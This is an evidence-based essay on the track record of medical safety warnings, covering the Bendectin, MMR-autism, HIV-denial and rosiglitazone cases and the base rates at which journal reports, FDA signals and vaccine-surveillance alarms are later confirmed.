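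The FDA approved Bendectin in 1956. The tablet combined doxylamine, an antihistamine, with vitamin B6 and, until 1976, an antispasmodic called dicyclomine. *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (2014), by Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, who all worked at the agency, reports that up to a quarter of pregnant women in the United States took it at the peak of its popularity. In the late 1960s doctors began writing to medical journals about malformed babies whose mothers had used it. The public remembered thalidomide, newspapers took up the story, and law firms ran publicity campaigns. Merrell Dow, the manufacturer, had faced more than 300 lawsuits by the time it stopped making the drug.

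Thalidomide had produced a rare and recognisable pattern of defects. But Brent (1995), in *Bendectin*, recounts that Bendectin's accusers blamed it for missing limbs, heart defects, cleft palates, deafness, club feet and even hereditary conditions. Brent calculated that, by coincidence alone, 30 million pregnancies in women taking a harmless drug would produce about 10,000 babies with limb defects and 240,000 with heart malformations.

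Cohort studies, which compare people who took a drug with people who did not, could answer whether Bendectin caused birth defects. Brent, who had testified for the manufacturer in four lawsuits, listed 13 of them, covering more than 13,000 women who took Bendectin and 120,000 who did not. *Bendectin and birth defects*, by McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues, pooled 16 cohort studies with 11 that started from affected babies and looked back at whether their mothers had taken the drug. The relative risk of any malformation was 0.95 (95% interval 0.88 to 1.04). For limb defects it was 1.11, and that interval also included 1.

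One of the cohort studies helps explain why alarming results kept appearing. Patricia Shiono and Mark Klebanoff studied 31,564 newborns in northern California and found no overall increase in major malformations after Bendectin (odds ratio 1.0, interval 0.8 to 1.4). Of the 58 kinds of malformation they tested separately, three were significantly more common after the drug, including congenital cataract at 5.3 times the odds. They pointed out that 58 tests of a harmless drug should give about three significant results at the usual 5% level (58 × 0.05 = 2.9). This comparison slightly favors the drug, because half of those chance results should make it look protective. Still, if the tests were independent, about 18% of such studies would find three or more results in the harmful direction. A lawyer who quoted the cataract figure without mentioning the other tests could therefore have badly misled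 a jury, even though the figure was accurate.

Much of this evidence existed before the withdrawal. In September 1980 the FDA's advisers reviewed 13 studies. Eleven found no association, and two suggested a weak one with heart defects and cleft palate. The advisers concluded unanimously that the data did not show a link. By then, an outsider should have thought a large effect very unlikely. Merrell Dow said it withdrew the drug for financial reasons, and its insurance premiums had reached $10 million a year, only $3 million less than its income from it.

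The withdrawal provided another test. If a quarter of pregnant women had been taking a drug that doubled the risk of some defect, the national rate of that defect should have fallen by a fifth once they stopped. Slaughter and colleagues report that birth defects were as common in 1985–87 as in 1978–80, and Kutcher, Engle and colleagues (2003), in *Bendectin and birth defects. II*, found no matching change in the specific defects they examined. This test misses small effects, since a 10% increase in risk among users would have changed the national rate by only about 2%.

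### The cost of losing the drug, and its return

American hospitals admitted 7 women with severe nausea and vomiting for every 1,000 live births between 1974 and 1980, and 15 or 16 between 1981 and 1987. With about 3.7 million births a year, that is roughly 30,000 extra admissions annually. Neutel and Johansen (1995), in *Measuring Drug Effectiveness by Default*, found a smaller rise in Canada (37% in 1983 and 50% in 1984) and thought the American increase was similar. They estimated the extra hospital costs for 1983 to 1987 at $73 million in the United States and $16 million in Canada. Some women also reportedly ended pregnancies because they feared they had harmed the fetus, but nobody knows how many.

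The FDA's *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999) allowed other companies to apply to sell copies. The Canadian company Duchesnay brought the same combination back to the United States as Diclegis, which the FDA approved in April 2013, according to *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination*.

The trial behind that approval makes the hospital figures harder to interpret. *Doxylamine-pyridoxine for nausea and vomiting of pregnancy randomized placebo controlled trial* (Persaud, Meaney and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed its data, obtained from the Canadian regulator. Women on the drug improved by 0.73 points more than women on placebo, on a 13-point scale. When the analysis included only women with complete data, the difference was 0.38 points and not statistically significant. The trial's planners had expected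 a difference of 3 points. Nobody in either group developed the most severe form of vomiting, so the trial cannot show whether the drug keeps women out of hospital. But losing a drug with so small an effect is unlikely to account for a doubling of admissions by itself. The false alarm probably did harm, though less than the admission figures suggest.

Researchers in Quebec later raised a much weaker version of the old suspicion. In *Antiemetic use in pregnancy and the risk of major congenital malformations*, Bérard, Sheehy and colleagues studied 45,623 pregnancies in which women had filled a prescription for the combination in the first three months. They found an odds ratio for major malformations of 1.07 (1.03 to 1.11). Panchaud, Cleary and colleagues (2022) replied on behalf of a European network of birth defect specialists in *The risk of questioning the safety of drugs considered safe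 in pregnancy*. They argued that prescription records do not show whether a woman took the tablets and often lack information on smoking and alcohol. They said these gaps could produce an increase this small. The network called the evidence "flawed" and saw no reason to change practice.

The French drug bulletin Prescrire gave more useful advice. Its *Doxylamine during pregnancy* (2020) kept doxylamine as the first-choice drug but advised doctors to mention the concern and use the lowest dose that gives relief. That seems right, since observational data can hardly confirm or exclude a 7% increase. The lawsuits alleged a far larger increase, which the evidence clearly contradicts.

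### William McBride's second warning

Widukind Lenz and William McBride, two of the doctors who had exposed thalidomide, took opposite sides over Bendectin. Lenz testified for the defence and McBride for the families, according to Brent's lists of expert witnesses, which came from the manufacturer's lawyers.

McBride said in 1980 that Debendox could deform a small percentage of embryos, according to The Independent's *Debendox doctor struck off*. Two years later he published animal experiments to support the idea in *Effects of Scopolamine Hydrobromide on the Development of the Chick and Rabbit Embryo* (McBride, Vardy and French, 1982). The experiments used scopolamine, also called hyoscine, a travel-sickness drug that Debendox did not contain. Scopolamine acts similarly to one Debendox ingredient, but the closest match, dicyclomine, had been absent from the American tablets since 1976. Eight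 pregnant rabbits drank scopolamine in their water, and two of them had 12 malformed fetuses between them. Eight others were injected with smaller doses, and none of their fetuses were malformed. Even taken at face value, these results were only slight evidence about a different drug and species.

The paper also contained falsified data. One of McBride's research assistants resigned after discovering that McBride had changed some of the original figures. McBride (1983), in *Note on the Paper 'Effects of Scopolamine Hydrobromide'*, said that the rabbits had swallowed less of the drug than stated, and blamed the water containers. An Australian radio programme accused him of fraud in 1987, and an inquiry led by a former chief justice agreed the next year. In February 1993 a medical tribunal found four of seven allegations about the experiments proved, including "deliberately selecting and culling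 data", as Milliken (1993) reported in *'Thalidomide doctor' guilty of medical fraud*. McBride admitted altering the dose figures. The tribunal struck him off the medical register, and his last appeal failed, as The Independent reported in *Final ignominy for Australian hero of thalidomide scandal*.

McBride may well have believed his own claims. He blamed the drug companies for his downfall and said, "I have a vested interest in protecting unborn babies." Humphrey (1992), in *Scientific Fraud*, thought it unclear how much of McBride's later work was fraudulent and how much was simply poor. His success in 1961 was a good reason for researchers to investigate Debendox when he raised the alarm, but by 1980 they had already done so, and his earlier success didn't justify trusting his opinion over 13 studies.

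### The MMR vaccine and autism

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children who had bowel symptoms and developmental disorders, most of them autism. The parents of eight of the children linked the start of the behavioural symptoms to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Wakefield proposed that the vaccine inflamed the bowel, letting proteins leak into the blood and damage the brain. He and his colleagues wrote in the paper that they had not proved a connection, but at the press conference for its publication he called for separate vaccines in place of MMR.

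*Vaccine Safety*, a review of vaccine myths, explains why Wakefield's paper could not show that MMR causes autism. Wakefield did not compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children. Signs of autism usually appear at about the age when children receive MMR, so some parents will notice them soon after the injection whatever the cause. The bowel symptoms also began after the signs of autism, although under his theory they should have come first.

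Coincidence could easily have produced eight cases, as a rough calculation shows. If 600,000 children a year receive the vaccine soon after their first birthday, and 1 in 1,000 develops autism for unrelated reasons, 600 of the children vaccinated each year will develop it. If their parents first notice symptoms at times spread evenly over the following year, 50 families will notice them within a month of the injection. A clinic known for its interest in the vaccine would attract some of those families. In 1998 an outsider should have thought the claim unlikely but worth testing, especially in countries that kept national records of vaccinations and diagnoses.

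Kreesten Madsen and colleagues followed 537,303 children born in Denmark between 1991 and 1998, about 18% of whom had not received the MMR vaccine. In 2002 they reported a relative risk of autism of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24) in the vaccinated children. Anders Hviid and colleagues later followed 657,461 Danish children born between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. Their 2019 paper reported a hazard ratio of 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02), so an average increase in autism risk of more than about 2% would be hard to reconcile with the data.

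Defenders of the claim pointed out that an average can hide harm to a small group of susceptible children. Hviid and colleagues therefore looked separately at children with an autistic sibling, and found no increase. Anjali Jain and colleagues did the same in 2015 with the insurance records of 95,727 American children. Among the 1,929 with an autistic older sibling, the relative risk at age two after one dose was 0.76 (0.49 to 1.18). That interval is wide, and the result may be biased because parents who already see signs of autism may delay the vaccine, which would lower the apparent risk among vaccinated children. Japan provides a check on this bias because it stopped using MMR in 1993, and autism diagnoses among children in Yokohama kept rising afterward.

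Wakefield's conduct came to light separately. He had received money from a lawyer's office with links to children in the study, according to *Vaccine Myth-Buster*. Ten of his 12 co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004. *The Lancet* retracted the whole paper in 2010 because it misrepresented the children's clinical data, and Britain's General Medical Council struck him off the medical register the same year. But the claim would have failed even if the paper had been honest, because the first Danish study had found evidence against it eight years before the retraction. The scientific evidence still counts against the claim, although the US government has recently changed what it says about vaccines and autism.

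Vaccination fell while researchers were testing the claim. The share of children in England who had received MMR by their second birthday dropped from 92% in 1995–96 to 80% in 2003–04. In a country with about 600,000 births a year, a drop that size leaves roughly 70,000 more toddlers unprotected each year. Laboratories in England and Wales confirmed 56 cases of measles in 1998 and 1,370 in 2008. In 2006 a 13-year-old boy became the first person in Britain to die of acute measles in 14 years. Children who had missed the vaccine remained at risk years later, and an outbreak centred on Swansea in 2012 and 2013 led to about 1,200 reported cases and one death.

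The *Lancet* paper was not the only cause. British newspapers gave the story far more attention in 2001 and 2002 than in 1998, and measles outbreaks also depend on chance introductions from abroad. The clearest evidence that publicity changed parents' behaviour comes from a newspaper campaign that began before Wakefield published. In 1997 the *South Wales Evening Post* ran a series of stories about children whose parents blamed MMR for their illnesses. Brendan Mason and Peter Donnelly later found that uptake had fallen by 13.6% in the paper's distribution area, which includes Swansea, and by 2.4% in the rest of Wales.

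### Denial that HIV causes AIDS

Peter Duesberg had better scientific credentials than McBride or Wakefield. He was a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and an authority on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless. He said researchers could find it in only a tiny fraction of a patient's immune cells, which seemed too few to destroy the immune system. Patients fell ill years after infection, whereas most viruses cause disease within weeks. American cases also remained concentrated among gay men and people who injected drugs, while he expected a new infection to spread more widely. Duesberg blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and later the AIDS drug AZT, and African cases on malnutrition and long-established diseases.

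His first two points were real puzzles in 1987. By 1995 researchers had found that an infected person produces and clears billions of virus particles a day, so a low count in the blood did not mean the virus was inactive.

A study by Sarah Darby and colleagues tested the rest of his argument. It followed more than 6,000 men with haemophilia in Britain, many of whom had caught HIV from contaminated clotting products. Among those with severe haemophilia, about 8 in every 1,000 died each year before the epidemic. The rate stayed at 8 in men without HIV but had reached 81 in men with HIV by 1991–92. Between 1985 and 1992, 403 infected patients died, compared with the 60 expected from the rates among uninfected patients. Recreational drugs could not plausibly explain that difference, so Duesberg's doubts, which were defensible when he first raised them, were no longer so eight years later. From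 1996, combinations of antiretroviral drugs also sharply reduced deaths from a disease that he said such drugs helped to cause.

South Africa's government later took up these claims. Around 2000, 20% of pregnant women in the country had HIV. *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance* traces Thabo Mbeki's interest to a newspaper article by a magistrate with no medical training, who had borrowed from American AIDS denialists. As president, Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and whether antiretroviral drugs were safe, and so did his health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang. Duesberg and his ally David Rasnick joined a presidential advisory panel, according to *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*. The government delayed antiretroviral treatment and nevirapine, a drug that makes a mother less likely to pass HIV to her baby. In 2002 the Constitutional Court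 ordered the government to make nevirapine available, and late in 2003 the government adopted a national treatment plan.

In 2008, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard published the best-known estimate of the harm. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* summarises their method. They counted the people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005, estimated how many could have received them under a reasonably feasible programme, and converted the shortfall into lost years of life using the drugs' average benefit.

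| Programme | People affected by the delay | Life-years lost | Average loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of people with HIV | 330,000 deaths | 2.2 million | about 7 years |
| Nevirapine for mothers and babies | 35,000 infected babies | 1.6 million | about 46 years |

The last column, life-years divided by people, helps interpret the famous figure of 330,000 deaths. The drugs available then postponed death from AIDS by several years on average, so the estimate counts people who died years too early.

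The result depends heavily on what was feasible. Antiretrovirals were extremely expensive in 2000, and the government had resisted giving them to pregnant women before Mbeki read the magistrate's article, so denial does not explain all of the delay. Johnson, May and colleagues (2017) also noted in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends* that earlier models of the treatment's effect had not been checked against South Africa's registered deaths. However, the economist Nicoli Nattrass reached a similar total by a different method. She used the Western Cape, a province that had defied national policy and provided the drugs sooner, as her benchmark and estimated 343,000 avoidable deaths between 1999 and 2007. A toll in the hundreds of thousands is therefore credible, although the exact number is unreliable.

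### Rosiglitazone and heart attacks

The dispute over rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, never ended so clearly. Steven Nissen, an early critic of rofecoxib, noticed that in several trials heart problems were slightly more common among people taking rosiglitazone. He and the statistician Kathy Wolski then found the company's trial results on a public website. GlaxoSmithKline had posted them to settle a lawsuit about one of its antidepressants, as Nissen recalls in *How a New Understanding of Drug or Drug Class Pharmacology Often Drives Drug Development*.

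In May 2007 Nissen and Wolski published a meta-analysis of 42 trials with 27,847 people. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high with rosiglitazone (1.03 to 1.98), and the odds of cardiovascular death were 1.64 times as high (0.98 to 2.74). *Thiazolidinediones* describes a second meta-analysis from that year, which pooled four trials with 14,291 people. That analysis found a similar excess of heart attacks and twice the risk of heart failure, but no increase in cardiovascular deaths.

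The heart attack finding rested on few events. Nissen and Wolski counted 86 heart attacks among 15,565 people on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among 12,282 in the comparison groups (0.59%). The drug looks slightly safer on these crude totals, but they are misleading because the trials enrolled patients at different levels of risk and some put many more patients on rosiglitazone than on the alternative. Nissen and Wolski were right to compare patients within each trial before combining the results, but most trials then contributed only a few heart attacks, or none. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the increase in heart attacks was no longer significant with other statistical corrections. Sonal Singh and Yoon Loke, two of the researchers behind the second meta-analysis, replied to Friedrich in *Rosiglitazone* that the estimated increase was similar whichever method one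 used.

A larger set of trials had the same problem. The FDA received data from 54 trials in 2010, and *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* reports that 15 of them recorded no major cardiovascular events. In another 21, events occurred in only one treatment group. In two thirds of the trials, patients in the comparison group were more likely to drop out, which gave researchers less time to observe heart attacks among them.

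GlaxoSmithKline was already running a trial to measure heart risk, called RECORD, which European regulators had requested in 2000. It compared rosiglitazone with standard drugs in 4,447 people. Results published in 2009 showed that cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions were about equally common in both groups (hazard ratio 0.99, 0.85 to 1.16). Heart failure was about twice as common with rosiglitazone. The hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), an interval that includes both no effect and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had found.

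In July 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased heart risk. Three years later the agency severely restricted the drug's use, and European regulators took it off the market. The FDA then asked independent experts at Duke University to review the raw data from the RECORD trial, and they confirmed the trial's original findings, as *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports. In November 2013 the agency announced that it would lift most of the restrictions. *Peroxisome proliferator-activated receptor agonists modulate neuropathic pain* says that RECORD "failed to uphold" the 2007 analysis, which is fair, but the trial did not refute that analysis either.

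In 2020 Joshua Wallach and colleagues used individual patient records from many of the company's trials to estimate odds ratios of 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) for heart attacks and 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) for heart failure. The warning about heart failure was therefore right, but the one about heart attacks remains unproven, though a modest increase is still possible. Patients lost relatively little while regulators argued, because doctors could prescribe other diabetes drugs, including pioglitazone from the same class.

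The argument also changed how companies test diabetes drugs. In December 2008 the FDA began asking manufacturers to show that new ones did not raise cardiovascular risk unacceptably. In the trial that tested this for semaglutide, patients taking the drug had fewer heart attacks and strokes than those taking placebo.

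## How often medical warnings turn out to be right

Measuring how often medical warnings prove right requires a base rate, the share of warnings in a defined group that later proved correct. The cases of thalidomide, Vioxx, Bendectin and the MMR vaccine cannot provide one, because they became famous for how they turned out. Researchers have measured several base rates, ranging from 0% to 78%.

Most of that spread comes from the choice of reference class, the group of past cases to which someone compares a new claim. In August 2024, the claim that Ozempic can blind people belonged to several such groups: warnings in medical journals, warnings about diabetes drugs and, for most people who came across it, things they had read online. Each group has a different record, and no rule determines which one to use, a difficulty that statisticians and philosophers call the reference class problem.

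### Suspicions in medical journals

In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (1982), Venning searched the 1963 issues of four leading journals for first reports of suspected drug reactions, to see what had become of each suspicion 18 years later. Venning, a medical officer at the British health department, found 52 such reports. Five were planned studies of effects that the drugs' known actions made likely. The other 47 were anecdotes, many describing a single patient.

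Venning judged 35 of the 47 anecdotes (74%) correct. He accepted 28 of those based on the original report, for example because the reaction followed the dose at once or came back when the patient took the drug again. He searched for later confirmation only of the other 19, and found it for 7 (37%). The 74% therefore depends largely on his own reading of 28 reports. The 37% is a better test, but with only 19 cases it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 59%.

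One of the seven was the suspicion that the contraceptive pill can cause heart attacks. The first confirming study came seven years after the original report, and doctors did not generally accept the link until 13 years after it. Anyone scoring the 1963 warnings in 1968 would have marked this one unconfirmed.

Some of the 12 suspicions that Venning could not confirm may also have been true. Eight involved rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and nobody had published another case. These could have been coincidences or real but very rare reactions. The other four involved common problems, such as hair loss in women on the pill, which only a large comparative study could have traced to a drug. In Venning's worst case, about two thirds of the poorly supported anecdotes were false alarms.

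Yoon Loke, who helped analyse the rosiglitazone trials, led a similar study of 63 suspected drug reactions reported in five journals in 1997. After almost six years, according to *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024), nobody had evaluated 52 of the 63 in detail, and controlled studies supported only three.

Those numbers allow very different base rates. The rate is 5% (3 of 63) if all 52 unexamined suspicions were false, and 87% if they were all true. Among the 11 that somebody examined, it is 27%. The study cannot narrow this range, because it does not show whether the unexamined suspicions were true.

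Loke and his colleagues concluded in 2006 that published case reports were of limited value. Russmann (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do*, objected that they were judging the reports by the wrong standard. He argued that case reports are meant to raise suspicions with little effort, so we should first ask whether most important drug harms come to light this way. That is a fair point, but it concerns how many real harms the reports catch, not how often the reports are right. Case reports could catch nearly every real harm and still be wrong most of the time. They would then be much more useful to a regulator, who can investigate each one, than to a patient who has to decide right away whether to take a drug.

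### Signals from databases of reports

Researchers can now publish a suspicion without having seen a patient. They use public databases of spontaneous reports and a method called disproportionality analysis, which compares how often a harm appears in reports about one drug and in reports about others. Let *a* be the number of reports about the drug that mention the harm and *b* the number that do not, and let *c* and *d* be the same counts for all other drugs. The reporting odds ratio is

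(*a* / *b*) ÷ (*c* / *d*)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention hair loss, compared with 5,000 of 1,000,000 reports about other drugs. The ratio is (20/980) ÷ (5,000/995,000), or about 4. A ratio of 4 does not mean the drug makes hair loss four times as common, because the database does not record how many people took it. If a news story prompted 20 more users to report hair loss they already had, the ratio would double to about 8.

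Online calculators produce the ratio in seconds, so one person can test hundreds of combinations in an afternoon. Some will look harmful by chance, as happened when 58 kinds of malformation were tested against Bendectin, and these are the most likely to be published in a journal.

Loke and colleagues found 56 new suspected reactions to 24 drugs in such analyses published between 2017 and 2021. By June 2023, they could find no study confirming any of the 56. A cohort study had found evidence against one of them, a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage. The 0% confirmation rate mostly reflects how rarely anyone follows up these signals.

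Regulators follow up more of their warnings. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) tracked 603 potential safety signals that the FDA had drawn from its database of spontaneous reports and made public between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 (68.5%). It took regulatory action on 322 of those (78%), nearly always by changing the label.

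The 78% figure doesn't measure how many of those warnings were right. Dhodapkar and colleagues also searched for published research on the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions* (Schneider, 2022) reports that the FDA had resolved 76 of these signals and acted on 60. Relevant research existed for 57 of the resolved signals, and for 17 of those (30%) at least one study supported the FDA's action. Case reports did not count as support, because they cannot show that a harm is more common with a drug than without it. The FDA had also assessed four of the signals in Sentinel, its system for studying patients' electronic health data, and none of those assessments supported its action.

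The other actions may still have been right, because the FDA can see unpublished trial data and the full text of each report, and some harms are too rare for a formal study. But HCPLive quotes the researchers as writing that the agency has "a low evidentiary threshold to change drug labeling".

The 78% also depends on how much sorting the FDA did before the count began. *Unknown adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reports in a hospital setting* started much earlier, with hospital reports of reactions that nobody had previously linked to the drug. The European Medicines Agency evaluated 6.1% of these suspected links, and 3.7% contributed to a signal. 3% led to a change in the product information or other measures to reduce the risk. The two regulators have different procedures, but the studies use almost the same test of success. A warning that the FDA has already listed as a potential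 signal is about 26 times as likely to pass that test as a new suspicion from a hospital ward.

### Signals from vaccine surveillance

The Vaccine Safety Datalink has the population figures that databases of spontaneous reports lack. It links the vaccination records and diagnoses of about 9 million people in eight American health care organisations, so researchers can compare the number of cases among vaccinated people with the number they would expect. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of weekly checks on five vaccines. According to slides by Lieu, a member of the team (*Data Needs for Signal Refinement*, 2010), the researchers chose the possible harms in advance from the literature and earlier reports, which gave them 30 vaccine-harm pairs to monitor.

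Ten signals appeared, and nine were spurious. Lieu attributes three of the nine to chance, two to miscoded diagnoses, and one each to an unsuitable comparison group, too few cases in the historical data, a change in how common the condition was, and a difference in patients' ages.

Some of the false signals looked alarming. Researchers found five recorded cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, after vaccination with the meningitis vaccine Menactra, when they expected about one. Chance alone would produce five or more cases only about once in 300 times. When the researchers read the patients' charts, they found that none of the five had the disease.

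The HPV vaccine briefly appeared to multiply the risk of appendicitis by 113, because one case occurred among the first 25 doses when 0.009 were expected. After 108,184 doses, there had been 19 cases, compared with 16.4 expected.

The one true signal concerned MMRV, which combines the MMR and chickenpox vaccines in a single injection. Seizures with fever clustered 7 to 10 days after the combined injection, when they were more than twice as common as after separate injections. Klein and Fireman (2010) calculated one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses, and the finding changed national vaccination policy.

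Only one of the ten alarms was correct, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. It is more striking that only one of the 30 pairs produced a correct alarm, since experts had picked all 30 as worth watching. The project also didn't make the nine false alarms public while it checked them, so they could not frighten parents.

| Study | Design | What counted as right | Result |
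|---|---|---|---|
| Venning, all anecdotes | 47 first reports from 1963, reviewed 18 years later | Convincing when published, or verified later | 35 (74%) |
| Venning, poorly supported anecdotes | 19 of those 47 reports | Verified later | 7 (37%) |
| Loke's earlier study | 63 suspected reactions published in 1997, reviewed after almost six years | Support from controlled studies | 3 (5%), with 52 never evaluated in detail |
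| Loke and colleagues | 56 new signals from report databases, published 2017–21 | Confirmation by a later study | 0, with 1 contradicted |
| Hospital study | Reports of previously unknown reactions | Change in product information or other risk measures | 3% |
| Dhodapkar and colleagues, all resolved signals | 413 FDA signals from 2008–19 | FDA took regulatory action | 322 (78%) |
| Dhodapkar and colleagues, signals with published research | 57 resolved FDA signals from 2014–15 | At least one study supported the FDA's action | 17 (30%) |
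| Yih and colleagues | 10 signals from monitoring five vaccines | Survived investigation | 1 (10%) |

The vaccine project is the only study here that investigated every warning, and Venning's reports had the longest time to be confirmed. Their results, 10% and 37%, are probably the best available guide to a warning that specialists take seriously but have not yet confirmed. A model could reasonably start in that range with a new warning from a medical journal, as long as it told the user how rough the range is. The July 2024 study of Ozempic arguably deserved a starting estimate near the top of that range, because it compared groups of patients and most of Venning's reports did not.

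### How often the official position fails

A user who asks whether doctors are playing down a danger also needs to know how often approved drugs turn out to have serious problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted safety withdrawals, additions to boxed warnings, and FDA safety communications. Seventy-one of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event, and the first typically came about four years after approval. Psychiatric drugs had almost four times the rate of other drugs. Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence of benefit, had about twice the rate of drugs without it.

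Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The same study therefore supports saying either that nearly a third of new drugs later have a safety problem or that about 1 in 74 proves too dangerous to sell. In the European study, one of the 498 medicines was withdrawn for safety reasons, though many of those medicines were newer.

Other counts vary just as much with the definition:

- *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. Some safety action followed for 69.2% of them, but only 11.5% received a new boxed warning and 3.8% left the market for safety reasons.
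- *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers drugs for rare diseases between 1999 and 2018. By coincidence, 69.2% of these also had a safety-related label change. A boxed warning or suspension affected 14.5%, and none left the market permanently for safety reasons.
- An older estimate, which *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites, gives a new drug a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years.

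Even the removal of a drug does not prove that its critics were right. In *US postmarketed drug removals*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) list 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026, classing 78 as withdrawn by the FDA and 88 as discontinued by their makers. The discontinued drugs include doxylamine for nausea in pregnancy, sold as Bendectin, and thiopental, whose maker objected to its use in executions. The classification is also unreliable in places, since Bindel and Seifert describe rofecoxib as banned, although Merck withdrew it voluntarily.

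A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser one. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of one leading journal and found 363 articles that tested established practices. Of these, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) supported it and the rest were inconclusive.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez et al., 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which cannot be reversed because doctors have not yet adopted them. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the rate was 24%.

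The 24% and 40% figures don't measure how much of ordinary medicine is wrong, because researchers seldom run expensive trials of things nobody doubts, and editors of leading journals may prefer surprising results. Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals; for the others, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. Experts also disagree about individual cases. Kacew, Haslam and Prasad (2024), in *Cross-sectional evaluation of medical reversals among National Institute of Health guideline practices*, examined American treatment guidelines from the COVID-19 pandemic. Paneth, Joyner and Casadevall, in *There was no reversal on convalescent plasma*, disputed their account of convalescent plasma, a treatment that gives patients antibodies from the blood of people who have recovered.

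A reversal may show that someone was right to call a popular operation or vitamin useless, but a trial that finds no benefit does not show that the treatment injured anyone. The 396 reversals came mostly from mainstream researchers running trials without industry money, and were published in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

### Why these rates do not carry over to social media

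No study in the table sampled claims from social media. An editor, and usually a reviewer, had approved the journal reports, and FDA staff had screened the agency's signals. This screening can greatly raise the share of warnings that turn out to be right.

Suppose doctors and patients form 1,000 suspicions about drugs, of which 50 (5%) are true. If journals publish 30 of the true suspicions and 50 of the 950 false ones, 30 of the 80 published suspicions (37.5%) are true, almost exactly the rate Venning found for his poorly supported reports. Applying that rate to all 1,000 suspicions would overestimate the number of true ones more than sevenfold. The 5% is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real one.

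Posts about official reports can mislead in the same way. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which received the RotaShield reports, accepts reports from anyone. *Meningococcal Vaccination* (2020), guidance from the US government's vaccine advisers, explains that VAERS data cannot determine whether a vaccine caused an event. A screenshot of a VAERS entry looks official, but nobody has established that the vaccine caused the harm it describes.

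Many medical warnings on social media repeat side effects that are already on the label, and those are usually true. Others accurately report a published study. An AI model should give such a post the same starting probability as the study, however excitable the person who shared it. It should start with a low probability only when a claim contradicts the official position and nobody can trace it to any evidence.

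### What people remember

Survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible, also affects how people remember medical warnings. Warnings that prove right become books, lawsuits or films, while false ones are usually forgotten. For example, few people have heard that a vaccine project once suspected Menactra of causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, because the suspicion went away.

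Suppose 50 out of 1,000 warnings are right, and the public remembers 40 of those and 40 of the 950 wrong ones. Half of the remembered warnings would be right, ten times the true rate of 5%. Notorious false alarms such as the one over MMR correct this impression a little, but most false alarms do not kill anyone or end a doctor's career, so few people hear of them.

Because of hindsight bias, people who know how a case ended overestimate how predictable the ending was. In the second week of monitoring the HPV vaccine, the relative risk of appendicitis stood at 113, a number that was almost meaningless at the time. If the vaccine had turned out to cause appendicitis, critics would now cite that week as the moment when officials ignored an obvious danger, even though the number would have been no more meaningful. The opposite error is just as easy to make. It was reasonable in 1998 to test whether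 MMR causes autism, but because it doesn't, the test can now seem like a waste of time.

Both biases also affect any list of past warnings used to teach or test a model. A list drawn from famous cases will contain too many vindicated warnings and too many spectacular frauds, and very few of the ordinary suspicions that someone raised once and nobody followed up.

### "They were wrong about Vioxx"

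People often defend a new warning by saying that officials were wrong about Vioxx, so they may be wrong again. This is a good argument against the view that regulators cannot miss a serious harm. Among the drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, 30.8% had a serious safety event within ten years of approval. An AI model that treated FDA approval as proof that no serious harm remained to be found would be wrong about roughly three new drugs in ten.

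The argument gives much less support to a particular claim. Suppose critics had accused each of the 222 drugs of causing ten different serious harms, or 2,220 accusations in all. Downing and colleagues counted 123 safety events. Even if each event concerned a separate harm and the critics had named every one, only 5.5% of their accusations would have been right. So there can be about a 30% chance that officials have missed something about a drug, but a far smaller chance that they have missed the harm described in a given post.

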